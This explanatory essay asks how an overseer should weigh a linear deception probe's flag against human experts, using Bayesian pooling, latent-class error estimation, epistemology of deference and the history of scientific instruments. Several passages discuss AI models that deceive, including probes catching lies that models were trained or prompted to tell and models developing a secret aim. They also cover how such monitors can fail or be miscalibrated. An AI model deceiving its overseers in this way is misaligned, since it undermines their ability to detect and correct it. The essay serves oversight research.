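Double counting can also happen through the patient's notes. If a nurse enters a kidney test result incorrectly, the pharmacist and the AI system may both accept the wrong dose because they read the same number. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat such overlapping evidence as independent, as radiologists have done with AI predictions. Seeing more evidence can't make people's decisions worse on average if they combine it correctly, but if they ignore the overlap, even an informative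 AI recommendation can make their decisions worse.

In their model, when the overlap is moderate, a weak AI system harms the person it advises until it becomes accurate enough to outweigh the double counting. When the overlap is large, letting the person decide alone, or the AI alone once it is good enough, is always better than giving the person the AI's advice. The model also implies that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system improves, if the system keeps drawing on the same pool of information. A more accurate probe that reads the same notes may therefore be no more independent of the pharmacist.

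### Averaging two probabilities

An overseer often has two probabilities but no record of how the sources' errors overlap, and may be tempted to average the two. Suppose the recalibrated probe gives a 64% chance that the dose is wrong and the pharmacist, when asked for a number, gives 3.3%. The linear average is (64 + 3.3)/2, or about 34%.

Logarithmic averaging instead takes the ordinary average of the log-odds (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024), which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1.78 and 0.034. The square root of their product is 0.247, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.

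The linear average is close to the 35% from Bayes' rule, but only by luck. If the pharmacist had objected, his record would imply a 72% chance of error, and both averages would give 68%:

| | Flag and approval | Flag and objection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 34% | 68% |
| Logarithmic average | 20% | 68% |
| Bayes' rule, independent errors | 35% | 98% |
| Bayes' rule, overlapping misses | 22% | 98% |

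An average always lies between the two numbers, so it can't represent two separate pieces of evidence that strengthen each other. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method is correct. Linear averaging is right when the two probabilities describe different situations, only one of which applies. For example, the notes might not make clear whether the patient is on dialysis. If the chance of error is 64% without dialysis and 3.3% with it, and both situations are equally likely, the overall chance of error is 34%. Logarithmic averaging is right in some special cases, such as when the starting odds are even and both sources have independent evidence but exaggerate it by doubling their log-odds.

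Multiplying the odds is right for independent evidence, but the starting odds must count only once. The probe's 64% and the pharmacist's 3.3% both already include the 10% base rate. Multiplying their odds, 1.78 and 0.034, gives 0.061, or a 6% chance of error. Dividing that by the starting odds of 1/9 removes the extra base rate and brings the chance back to 35%.

The two averages differ most when one source is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of probabilities of 0.1% and 50%, which have a linear average of 25% and a logarithmic average of about 3%. Logarithmic averaging therefore suits a source whose extreme probabilities are well calibrated. It would be dangerous with a probe like the one Mishra and colleagues tested, which gave a wrong medical answer a 100% chance of being correct. A score of exactly 100% would override the pharmacist's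 doubts unless the pharmacist was completely certain the answer was wrong.

Tammet and colleagues prove that linear averaging, logarithmic averaging and plain multiplication of the odds always give probabilities on the same side of 50%, so tests of simple accuracy won't show which method is best. A hospital that would stop a dose when the chance of error is still far below 50% needs an accurate probability.

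### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Everything so far depends on error rates that the hospital measured by checking past answers. Checking is expensive, and it may be impossible for a claim about a model's hidden beliefs. Statistical methods can estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among the sources alone.

Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). In the hospital example, it needs at least three judges, say a pharmacist, a doctor and a probe. It starts with a rough probability that each answer is wrong, such as the share of judges who object. It uses these probabilities to calculate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then applies Bayes' rule with those rates to improve the probability for each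 answer. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

This can work because, if judges err independently, they agree more often than chance only to the extent that they all track the truth. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each judge. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative judges are enough if their errors are independent. With only a pharmacist and a probe, there are three numbers and five unknowns.

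Hui and Walter found a way to manage with two judges by using two populations with different base rates. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* applies their method to blood tests. In each population,

P(both positive) = Se₁Se₂π + F₁F₂(1 − π)

where π is the base rate, Se is a test's sensitivity and F is its false-positive rate. Similar equations cover the other three combinations of results. Two populations give six independent numbers for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and two base rates. A hospital could compare its kidney unit with a general ward. However, the method requires each judge to have the same error rates in both places, and probes often don't when the subject changes. It also requires independent errors.

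With the hospital's figures, the equation predicts that the pharmacist and the probe will both object to 57 of 1,000 answers. When their misses overlap, they both object to 69. A method that assumes independence can fit the 12 extra joint objections by overestimating how accurate both of them are.

Medical tests often overlap. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that several tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may all work better on severe cases. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated the effects of such overlap in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Each of their 1,000 simulated datasets contained 500 people who took five tests. Four were similar blood tests that tended to miss the same infected people, and the fifth was a bacterial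 culture with separate errors and a 1% false-positive rate.

When the analysis assumed independence, it tended to treat the culture's result as a false alarm if the culture found an infection that the four blood tests had missed. Its 95% intervals for how often the culture correctly cleared healthy people contained the true value in only 8% of the datasets, compared with 97% when the analysis allowed for the overlap. An overseer who used this kind of analysis on four similar probes and one pharmacist could likewise conclude that the pharmacist was unreliable because he caught what the probes missed.

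Treating the culture as perfect was even worse, and the resulting intervals never contained the true value. An overseer makes the same mistake if she assumes that the pharmacist is always right and counts every disagreement as the probe's error.

Statisticians can include the overlap in an analysis, but they have to choose its form. In real data from 320 patients in Thailand, Keddie and colleagues found that the estimated sensitivity of the culture ranged from 60% to 74% depending on that choice.

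Gorbett and colleagues had the same problem with language models. They used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would accept the same false claim. On film reviews, the true rate exceeded that limit for about two thirds of the pairs.

They also propose a check that needs neither labels nor independence. It uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error, so their joint error rate is at least the rate at which this happens. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. The check would probably find few shared errors at the hospital, because a pharmacist rarely approves a dose and also agrees that it is wrong.

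Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the verdicts alone cannot guarantee anything higher than this minimum. If two judges accept one claim of a pair and reject the other, their verdicts look the same whichever claim is true. For claims about a drug dose, a measured blood level can be used to decide between them.

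## Whether to defer: positions in epistemology

A measured blood level could settle the dispute about the antibiotic, but the overseer has to form a view before she has that measurement. Two debates in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, are relevant to her problem. One is about how far to revise your view towards that of somebody who is as likely to be right as you are, and the other is about what to do when somebody is more likely to be right. Both debates were first about disagreements between people, and writers on medical ethics have since extended them to AI systems.

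### Disagreement between equals

An epistemic peer is someone who is as likely as you are to be right about the matter at hand. On the equal-weight view, a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as your own. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that neither should stay confident in her own figure, even if it is correct.

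Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view by arguing that denying it has an absurd consequence. Suppose the pharmacist regards a colleague as his peer but gives himself a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, he will expect to have been right in about 70 of them. He can then conclude that he is the better pharmacist, even though nobody has checked any of the answers.

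Wilson quotes Elga's rule in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*. Under this rule, when an adviser disagrees with you, the probability you assign to being right should equal the probability you would have assigned, before thinking the issue through, to being right in a disagreement like this. Elga also applies the rule to advisers who are better or worse than you, so it doesn't always give 50%.

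The overseer hasn't judged the dose herself, so she can apply the rule directly to the hospital's record. If the probe and the pharmacist tend to miss the same errors, the record contains about 56 answers that he approved and the probe flagged. He was right in 44 of those cases, so she should give him a 78% chance of being right this time. She can't dismiss the probe on the grounds that the dose is correct, because that is the question in dispute.

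One objection to the equal-weight view is that it seems to require suspending judgment on nearly everything interesting, because clever and well-informed friends disagree about so much. Elga denies this, arguing that people who disagree about abortion, for instance, usually disagree about many related questions too, so they have no neutral reason to regard each other as peers on the subject. An auditor could likewise deny that a deception probe is her peer if she also rejects its classifications of role-play and of beliefs that a prompt has changed. But her argument would be weak if her record on undisputed cases were no better than the probe's.

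Averaging probabilities can also give different results depending on whether people do it before or after updating on new evidence, which is Wilson's concern. Suppose one doctor puts the chance of error at 20% and another at 80%, and they settle on the average, 50%. A laboratory result with a likelihood ratio of 4 then raises this to 80%. If each had updated on the result before averaging, they would have reached 50% and 94%, and the average would have been 72%. Averaging the log-odds gives 80% in either order.

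Kelly (2010) accepts that two equally placed spectators who disagree about which horse won a close race should both suspend judgment. But he rejects the equal-weight view because it ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose a patient's notes support a 10% chance that a dose is wrong. One pharmacist reads them correctly and says 10%, while another misreads them and says 70%. If they split the difference, both move to 40%, as if they had read the notes equally well. If two careless pharmacists instead say 60% and 80%, the equal-weight view lets them settle on 70% and count it as reasonable, even though nothing in the notes supports it. Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which each person should consider the original evidence together with the fact that the other disagrees.

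Defenders of equal weight can reply that splitting the difference is the right response to learning about the disagreement, but doesn't excuse anyone's earlier mistakes. They can also point out that a careless pharmacist feels as sure of his reading as a careful one. That matters less for the overseer, because she can have someone else repeat the calculation. If the calculation holds up, Kelly's view gives her a reason to trust the pharmacist more than his general record alone would justify.

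When a probe scores a model's denial as a lie, repeating the work doesn't help if an honest model would have given the same denial. Kelly's and Elga's views then lead to much the same approach, which is to look at how often each source has been right.

### Whether a readout can be an equal

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that an AI diagnostic system can't be a physician's peer. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons and change the other's mind. An AI system doesn't give reasons in this sense or respond to a doctor's reasons, so the doctor can't resolve the conflict and can only pick a side. Kempt and Nagel don't think tools for interpreting AI systems solve this, because the tools reveal correlations that the doctor has to interpret.

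All of this applies to a linear probe, which outputs only a number. Kempt and Nagel also warn that a doctor who keeps adjusting a system until its output looks sensible will only confirm what he already thought. An engineer who investigates a disputed flag can make the same mistake unless she chooses her tests in advance.

They compare the AI system to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis but dies before the two can discuss it. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. Even if they are right, the doctor would be foolish to ignore the diagnosis, because it is as good evidence as it was when the colleague was alive, although he can no longer explain it.

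Exchanging reasons therefore matters for settling a dispute by discussion and for sharing responsibility, but a verdict can count as evidence even when no reasons are exchanged. Elga's rule needs only a probability of being right, which the hospital can measure. A probe could be as likely as the pharmacist to be right about common antibiotics but not about patients with failing kidneys.

The expert and the readout must also address the same question. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of medical AI, in which a clinician and an algorithm perform the same clinical task and someone then weighs their answers. A flag that records what the AI represents as false fits the peer model only if the hospital has separately measured how often flagged doses are wrong.

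### Letting an authority's verdict replace your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski argues that we should give an authority's judgment more than equal weight with our own. In Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for acting and isn't just one more reason to weigh. Zagzebski applies this account to belief. In her view, if a doctor is an authority for you on some question, you should adopt her verdict in place of your own reasons. Philosophers call this replacement preemption.

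Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out the main argument for preemption, which appeals to track records. If you always follow an authority who is right more often than you are, you will be right as often as she is. Sometimes following your own reasons instead would make you right less often, so the conclusion is that you should set them aside.

Suppose the authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70% correctly, with independent errors. You will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and she will be right on 27 of those. If you side with yourself in a random half of the disagreements, your accuracy will be 80%, compared with 90% if you always follow her.

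But people don't have to pick their exceptions at random. If you overrule her only in five cases where you know something decisive that she doesn't, and you are right in four of them, your accuracy rises to 93%. The patient who started dialysis this morning is one such case. A defender of preemption can fairly reply that the dialysis is also evidence about the authority, since it shows she lacked a crucial fact. Preemption would then exclude only your own reasons about the dose, not your reasons for thinking she is unreliable in this case. But this makes preemption much less strict.

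Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems than for people. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered what they know. They may not notice when it goes wrong, because it doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a confused expert might. And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output is left with none. The point about hesitation applies fully to a badly calibrated probe, but less to a well-calibrated one, because a score near 0.5 then indicates uncertainty.

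Preemption helps the overseer little in either of our cases. She isn't an expert on the dose, so both the pharmacist and the probe could be authorities for her, and she can't let two conflicting verdicts replace her reasons. In the denial case, the argument fails at an earlier step, because nobody has shown that a probe is more reliable than an auditor when a model has developed a secret aim of its own, though probes have good records on some lies that researchers trained into models.

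### Adding the verdict to the total evidence

Lange's alternative is to treat an AI system's verdict as one reason among others, to be weighed with the user's own. By default, the user still defers to a system with a proven advantage. She withholds or reconsiders that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain where somebody has validated the system.
- The system has shown bias or recurring errors.
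- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

All four conditions are sensible, but the third applies to most of the disputes that concern us. The hospital's pharmacist and its probe are comparably reliable, so on Lange's account the overseer shouldn't defer to the probe automatically. The account doesn't specify how much she should believe the probe, though. To work that out, she needs the joint error rates of the probe and the pharmacist.

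When none of the four conditions applies, Lange's user defers, much as she would under preemption. A preemptionist who allows evidence about the authority's limits would also accept most of the exceptions. The practical difference is that Lange's user keeps thinking about the case herself, which Lange argues preserves her skills and lets her notice when an exception applies. He also expects few current AI systems to qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to detect failures.

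In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reject an assumption behind both views, that high accuracy can make an AI system an expert or oblige people to rely on it. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. However, they also argue that a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

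Lange answers that authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable information, whether or not the source has beliefs. But the overseer doesn't need to settle who is right about the word "expert". A doctor who ignores a thermometer reading of 40°C because thermometers lack expertise has made a mistake. The idea of a hybrid of person and tool is more useful, because it suggests asking what an engineer who knows the probe well concludes from the flag, as well as what the score is. Pairing a person with a tool isn't enough, though. Most radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment failed to combine an AI system's predictions properly with their own readings.

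### More information or better judgment

In 2004, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished between two reasons for deferring to someone. You might defer to a "database expert" because they have more information than you do, or to an "analyst expert" because they are better at assessing what a given body of evidence supports. A night nurse may be a database expert on how a patient slept, while a visiting professor who has never met the patient may be an analyst expert on what the symptoms mean.

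The two call for different kinds of deference. Let Y be the claim that the dose is wrong. For a database expert who gives Y a probability of x, the rule is

P(Y | expert's probability is x) = x.

This works only while the expert knows everything relevant that you know. For an analyst expert, you first add your own evidence E:

P(Y | E, and expert's probability given E is x) = x.

In his paper, Elga similarly says that if you defer completely to an adviser, whom he calls a "guru", you should believe what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence.

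For a probe's score, the database rule is the same equation as calibration. An overseer who knows only that a calibrated probe gave a score of 0.64 should put the chance of error at 64%. Once she learns that the pharmacist approved the dose, she knows something the probe's score doesn't reflect, and the rule no longer applies.

A readout is mainly a source of information. This is clearest with the denial, because the probe's reading may depend on the model's weights, which the transcript doesn't show. The auditor therefore has good reason to take the flag seriously even if she is much better than any probe at interpreting behaviour. The readout's advantage is smaller with the dose, because the pharmacist can examine the patient, though the activations may contain something the model learned from medical texts he hasn't read.

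A linear probe is a poor analyst because it computes the same weighted sum for every case and cannot reassess a case in light of a new fact. An engineer can add "the patient started dialysis this morning" to the model's input and take a new reading, but if the score falls appropriately, the change mostly reflects the model's processing of the new fact, not the probe's. The new reading is still useful because it tests whether the flag depended on that fact being missing.

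### When to consult a second physician

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for AI systems that diagnose patients. The physician may proceed if the system confirms his diagnosis, but another physician must give an opinion if the system contradicts it. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, they add that a physician might be tempted to look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit his own to it. They suggest, as one remedy, a system that responds only after the physician has given his diagnosis.

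Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as well. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They argue that if disagreement with an AI system calls for another physician, agreement does too. Hospitals would then save no time by using AI, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

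The hospital's figures support part of each position. The pharmacist approved 903 of the 1,000 past answers. With overlapping misses, they divide like this:

| Answers the pharmacist approved | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 56 | 12 | 21–22% |
| Not flagged | 847 | 18 | 2.1% |

A flagged answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the hospital has good reason to send flagged answers to a second pharmacist first. But checking only those would miss 18 of the 30 errors, which are in cases where the probe and the pharmacist agree. Checking everything would take 903 reviews instead of 56. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can hide mistakes, but it doesn't follow that every agreement needs the same scrutiny as a disagreement.

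The rule also needs rewording for readouts. Kempt and Nagel are concerned with an AI system whose diagnosis contradicts the physician's. In the hospital, the system recommended the dose and the pharmacist approved it, and only the probe reading the system's activations flagged the dose. Taken literally, the rule would let the dose through. The hospital would have to count a flag as a disagreement even when the system's answer matches the pharmacist's.

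A second opinion on the denial is useful only if the second auditor does something the first did not. Another person who reads the same sincere-looking transcript will probably reach the same conclusion for the same reason.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue against any standard rule, whether it tells clinicians to defer to the AI, overrule it or ask a colleague. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced physician, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Consulting a second physician might cause a dangerous delay or add a third option.

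Pozzi and colleagues would first ask where the disagreement comes from. Dr Parker may have evidence that the AI lacks, such as how the patient looks and what he says about his past use of blood thinners. She may also weigh the same evidence differently from the AI, or place a different value on avoiding a clot relative to avoiding a bleed. She might then choose a short course of treatment, which takes the AI's recommendation into account without following it.

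The advice to compromise is good for a treatment decision with several reasonable options, but less helpful when only one side can be right. A denial is either a lie or it isn't, and a dose halfway between a safe one and a dangerous one may still be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues also built their case around an imaginary system, so it can't show how often a compromise would help patients.

Their criticism of deference is partly that researchers exaggerate how accurate medical AI is. Microsoft's MAI-DxO far outperformed physicians on very hard cases, which makes that claim harder to defend for diagnosis but is little evidence about activation readouts. They also make the case for deference look simpler than it is. They quote an argument that deferring to an algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from several experts, but the original sentence continues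 "especially for a novice". The argument's conclusion is that deferring lacks proper support as long as algorithms are opaque and overconfident and nobody can assess how reliable they are.

Automatically overruling a computer system can also be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, where five people suffered serious injuries after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

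### Testimony or instrument

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) contrasts relying on a colleague with relying on an algorithm. People rely on a colleague's word partly because he takes responsibility for it. He has examined the patient, can explain his opinion and belongs to a profession that punishes incompetence. An algorithm comes with published performance figures, which describe a population of cases rather than the individual patient. A doctor's mistakes tend to be idiosyncratic, while an algorithm's can affect a whole subgroup of patients in every hospital that uses it.

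On this comparison, a readout is better treated as an instrument than as testimony, because nobody asserts anything when a probe produces a score. The overseer should ask how often the readout is wrong, in which cases, and when somebody last checked, as she would with a blood test. The same applies to free-text readouts. A fluent sentence about a model's hidden goal reads like testimony, but no speaker believes it or will answer for it.

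The strongest reason to hesitate is that an instrument can have other people's testimony built into it. If pharmacists labelled the probe's training examples, its flag partly reflects their opinions. The overseer then needs to know who the labellers were and what they could see, as she would with second-hand testimony.

She can also treat the pharmacist as an instrument, using his error rates and ignoring his explanations. But she would lose what he can add about this case, such as the news about dialysis. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, gives another reason to want explanations. He distinguishes strong from weak deference and argues that only weak deference is appropriate in court or wherever people can publicly justify relying on experts. An overseer who may have to explain her decision to a patient's family is in a similar position. A probe score of 0.9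 does little to justify her decision unless she can also produce the probe's record on similar cases.

Accountability is often the main argument for siding with the human. Kempt and Nagel point out that a physician has to answer for the final diagnosis, and that a machine can't. This is a good reason for a person to make the decision, but it doesn't make that person's opinion more likely to be true. If there is a 22% chance that the dose is wrong, based on the record, the possibility that the pharmacist could lose his licence doesn't change that. The overseer can take responsibility for either acting on the flag or ignoring it.

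Accountability can improve an expert's accuracy, because he may check a decision more carefully if he expects to explain it, and the overseer can question him about it. But accountability can also make his opinion less informative. A pharmacist who thinks he will be blamed for ignoring a flag has a reason to object to the dose even if he believes it is right, so his objection is weaker evidence that the dose is wrong.

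## How new instruments have been set against established experts

An overseer who treats a probe as an instrument should trust it only as far as somebody has checked it. Checking it requires cases where the truth is already known, but people usually build instruments to learn what they can't otherwise find out. A probe would be most useful for catching a false denial that no auditor can detect, and in that case the auditor has no known answer to compare with the probe's reading.

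Scientists have had the same problem with thermometers, telescopes and dating methods. Some of the new readings contradicted the leading experts, and the readings weren't always right.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that judging whether an experimental result is correct involves a circle with no logical way out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains, scientists take a result to be correct if a properly working apparatus produced it, but a properly working apparatus is just one that gives correct results. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He thought scientists escape it by negotiating with one another, and that their careers and interests influence the outcome more than any rule of evidence does.

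His main example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Whether the fault lay in Weber's detector or in the other six depended on whether waves of that strength existed, and nobody had a confirmed wave to test the detectors on.

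Weber's critics used pulses of known energy as a substitute for gravitational waves. They sent the pulses into their own detectors and could detect them, but Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. They also exchanged data and programs, and found no waves when they tried Weber's analysis on their own data. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences in data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart.

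Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, thinks this gave physicists good reason to reject Weber's results. Collins points out on his Cardiff University page that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration. Physicists could dispute whether an artificial pulse affects a detector as a real wave would. *Conflicting expert testimony and the search for gravitational waves* (2009) looks for common ground between Franklin and Collins and calls the dispute both social and evidential. That seems right, although the four-hour gap would have damaged Weber's case under almost any rules for judging evidence.

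Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that gravitational waves are not a typical case, and that it is usually clear whether a substitute signal is good enough. Deception probes look more like the gravitational-wave case. The substitutes here are models that researchers train to lie, which play the same role as the artificial pulses, and nobody knows how closely they resemble a model that has developed a secret aim of its own. The substitutes also don't resemble one another very well. Cooney and colleagues' probes were much better at catching lies that models were prompted to tell than lies they were trained to tell.

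Physicists eventually detected gravitational waves, and announced it in February 2016. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, asks why nobody in the mainstream doubted this claim, and says a sociologist can't just answer that the waves were real this time. But there were ordinary reasons to believe the claim. Two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart had recorded the same signal within milliseconds, and its shape matched what general relativity predicts for merging black holes. The team had also practised in 2010, when a few members secretly added a realistic fake signal to the data and the others found it without knowing it was fake.

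### Franklin's strategies

Franklin lists strategies that physicists use to argue that a result is correct, but he doesn't offer a rule for breaking the regress. He adds these strategies to two that the philosopher Ian Hacking had described, which come first in the table. The examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Change the object and look for the predicted effect | Inject fluid into a cell and watch it change shape under the microscope |
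| Use a different kind of instrument | Find the same dense bodies in cells with light and electron microscopes |
| Reproduce known results | Check that a new spectrometer shows the known lines of hydrogen |
| Reproduce distortions that ought to be there | Find the spectrum of the oil when the sample is in an oil paste |
| Rule out other explanations | Exclude lightning, dust and faulty telemetry before reporting electric discharges in Saturn's rings |
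| Argue from the pattern of the results | Observe that the spots of light near Jupiter eclipse one another as moons would |
| Explain the result with a well-supported theory | Compare the W particle's measured mass (81 ± 5) with the predicted one (82 ± 2.4) |
| Build the apparatus on a well-supported theory | Rely on the physics behind the radio telescope |
| Use statistics | Require a bump in the data to stand well above the background |

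None of these checks guarantees a correct result, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can. Some are easy to misuse. In the 1960s particle physicists announced a new particle when a bump stood three standard deviations above the background, which happens by chance in 0.27% of cases. But they plotted so many graphs each year that some chance bumps of this size were likely, so they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%. An engineer who tries hundreds of combinations of layer, token and training set, then reports the best probe, needs a similar correction.

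Reproducing known results can also go wrong if investigators stop looking for errors too soon. Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors when they got a value of 1, as their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value.

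Giacomo Morpurgo's search for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge looks similar. His apparatus at first gave a continuous spread of charges. He moved two metal plates further apart, got only whole-number charges, and concluded that the apparatus now worked. The sociologist Andrew Pickering describes this as adjusting the equipment until it fitted a theory Morpurgo would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that decades of earlier experiments had shown that charge comes in whole units, so the spread indicated a fault. An engineer could give the same defence for adjusting a probe until it matched measured blood levels, but not for adjusting it until it matched what the pharmacists expected.

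### Thermometers and the sense of heat

The philosopher Hasok Chang examined an older version of the regress in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Suppose scientists want to know the temperature X but can observe only Y, the height of a liquid in a tube, so they need the law X = f(Y). To find f, they must compare heights with temperatures, which they can't yet measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws").

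People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. They gave some trust to early thermometers because the liquid rose in things that felt hotter, and could then use the thermometers to correct that sense. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading. People sided with the thermometer because it was more plausible that the water had one temperature than two. They still used touch as a rough check, since a thermometer that read higher in snow than in boiling water was obviously broken.

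Thermometers also contradicted each other. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked those two points on each tube and divided the space between them evenly. Their agreement there is not evidence that they agree on the rest of the scale. Jayabahu's two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies for much the same reason, but they gave opposite results for rivals.

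In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the temperature. If temperature is a single quantity, two thermometers of the same type should agree in the same place. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass increasingly disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this was not final proof, and that somebody still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

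Regnault's test takes little effort to run on probes. An engineer can train several on different samples of the same data and see whether they agree on the disputed dose. Klein's probes for "surgeon or nurse" were equally accurate, but they would probably have failed this test because they responded so differently to gender. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because all the probes could have learned the same mistake from the labels.

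Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists use beliefs they can't prove to build an instrument, then use the instrument to correct some of those beliefs. Pharmacists' labels can be a reasonable starting point for a probe, as bodily sensation was for the thermometer, and a later probe may expose mistakes in them. But people had a reason to trust the thermometer over their hands that didn't depend on touch. An overseer needs a similarly independent reason, such as the level of the drug in a patient's blood, before she trusts the probe over the people who labelled its examples.

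### Galileo's telescope

In January 1610, Galileo's telescope showed small points of light around Jupiter. People could check the telescope's view of a distant building by walking up to the building, but they had no such check for Jupiter. Galileo demonstrated the telescope to scholars in Bologna that April, and one of them, Martin Horky, reported that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where some stars appeared double. Horky was hostile to Galileo, but his objection was fair, because early lenses did produce spurious images and a faint light against a dark sky is a harder test of a lens than a church tower.

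Johannes Kepler saw the moons later that summer, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen them with other telescopes by the end of the year, which settled the matter. The pattern of the observations was also evidence that the moons were real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a bad lens might create stray spots, but would hardly create spots that pass through eclipses and move like a small planetary system. The moons also obey the law that Kepler published for the planets in 1619, by which the cube of the orbit's radius divided by the square of its period is constant. Io circles at 5.9 times Jupiter's radius in 1.77 days and Callisto at 26.3 times in 16.69 days, which gives between 65 and 66 for both.

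### Radiocarbon dating and the Egyptologists

Radiocarbon dating is the most useful of these cases for an overseer, because at different times the instrument corrected the experts and the experts were right about the instrument. Cosmic rays produce a radioactive form of carbon in the atmosphere, and living things take it in. When they die the supply stops, and half of what remains decays every 5,730 years. The age of a sample is therefore

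t = (5,730 / ln 2) × ln(A₀/A) ≈ 8,267 × ln(A₀/A)

where A is its radioactivity per gram of carbon now and A₀ is what it was at death. A piece of linen with 60% of its original radioactivity is about 4,200 years old. Nobody can go back and measure A₀, so Willard Libby, the chemist who developed the method, assumed that it had always been the same as in living things today.

Arnold and Libby (1949) tested this assumption in *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content* by measuring wood whose age they could learn from tree rings or archaeologists.

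| Sample | Expected age (years) | Radiocarbon age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas fir from a cave in the American Southwest | 1,372 ± 50 | 1,100 ± 150 |
| Egyptian coffin, Ptolemaic period | 2,149 ± 150 | 2,300 ± 450 |
| Palace floor in Syria | 2,624 ± 50 | 2,600 ± 150 |
| Californian redwood | 2,928 ± 52 | 3,005 ± 165 |
| Funeral boat of Sesostris III | 3,792 ± 50 | 3,700 ± 400 |
| Tombs of Zoser and Sneferu, combined | 4,600 ± 75 | 4,750 ± 250 |

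Only one of the six averages missed by more than one standard deviation, which is no more than chance would produce. Arnold and Libby concluded that their assumption was probably sound for wood up to 4,600 years old.

The test was weaker than it looked, because with margins of 250 to 450 years on the Egyptian samples, it could easily miss an error of several centuries. Combining the results from the two oldest tombs also hid a discrepancy. Libby (1980), in *Archaeology and Radiocarbon Dating*, recalled that the first sample his team dated, acacia wood from Zoser's tomb, came out at 3,979 years when the expected age was 4,650. A better figure for the half-life raised the result only to about 4,100. He admitted they should have taken the discrepancy more seriously.

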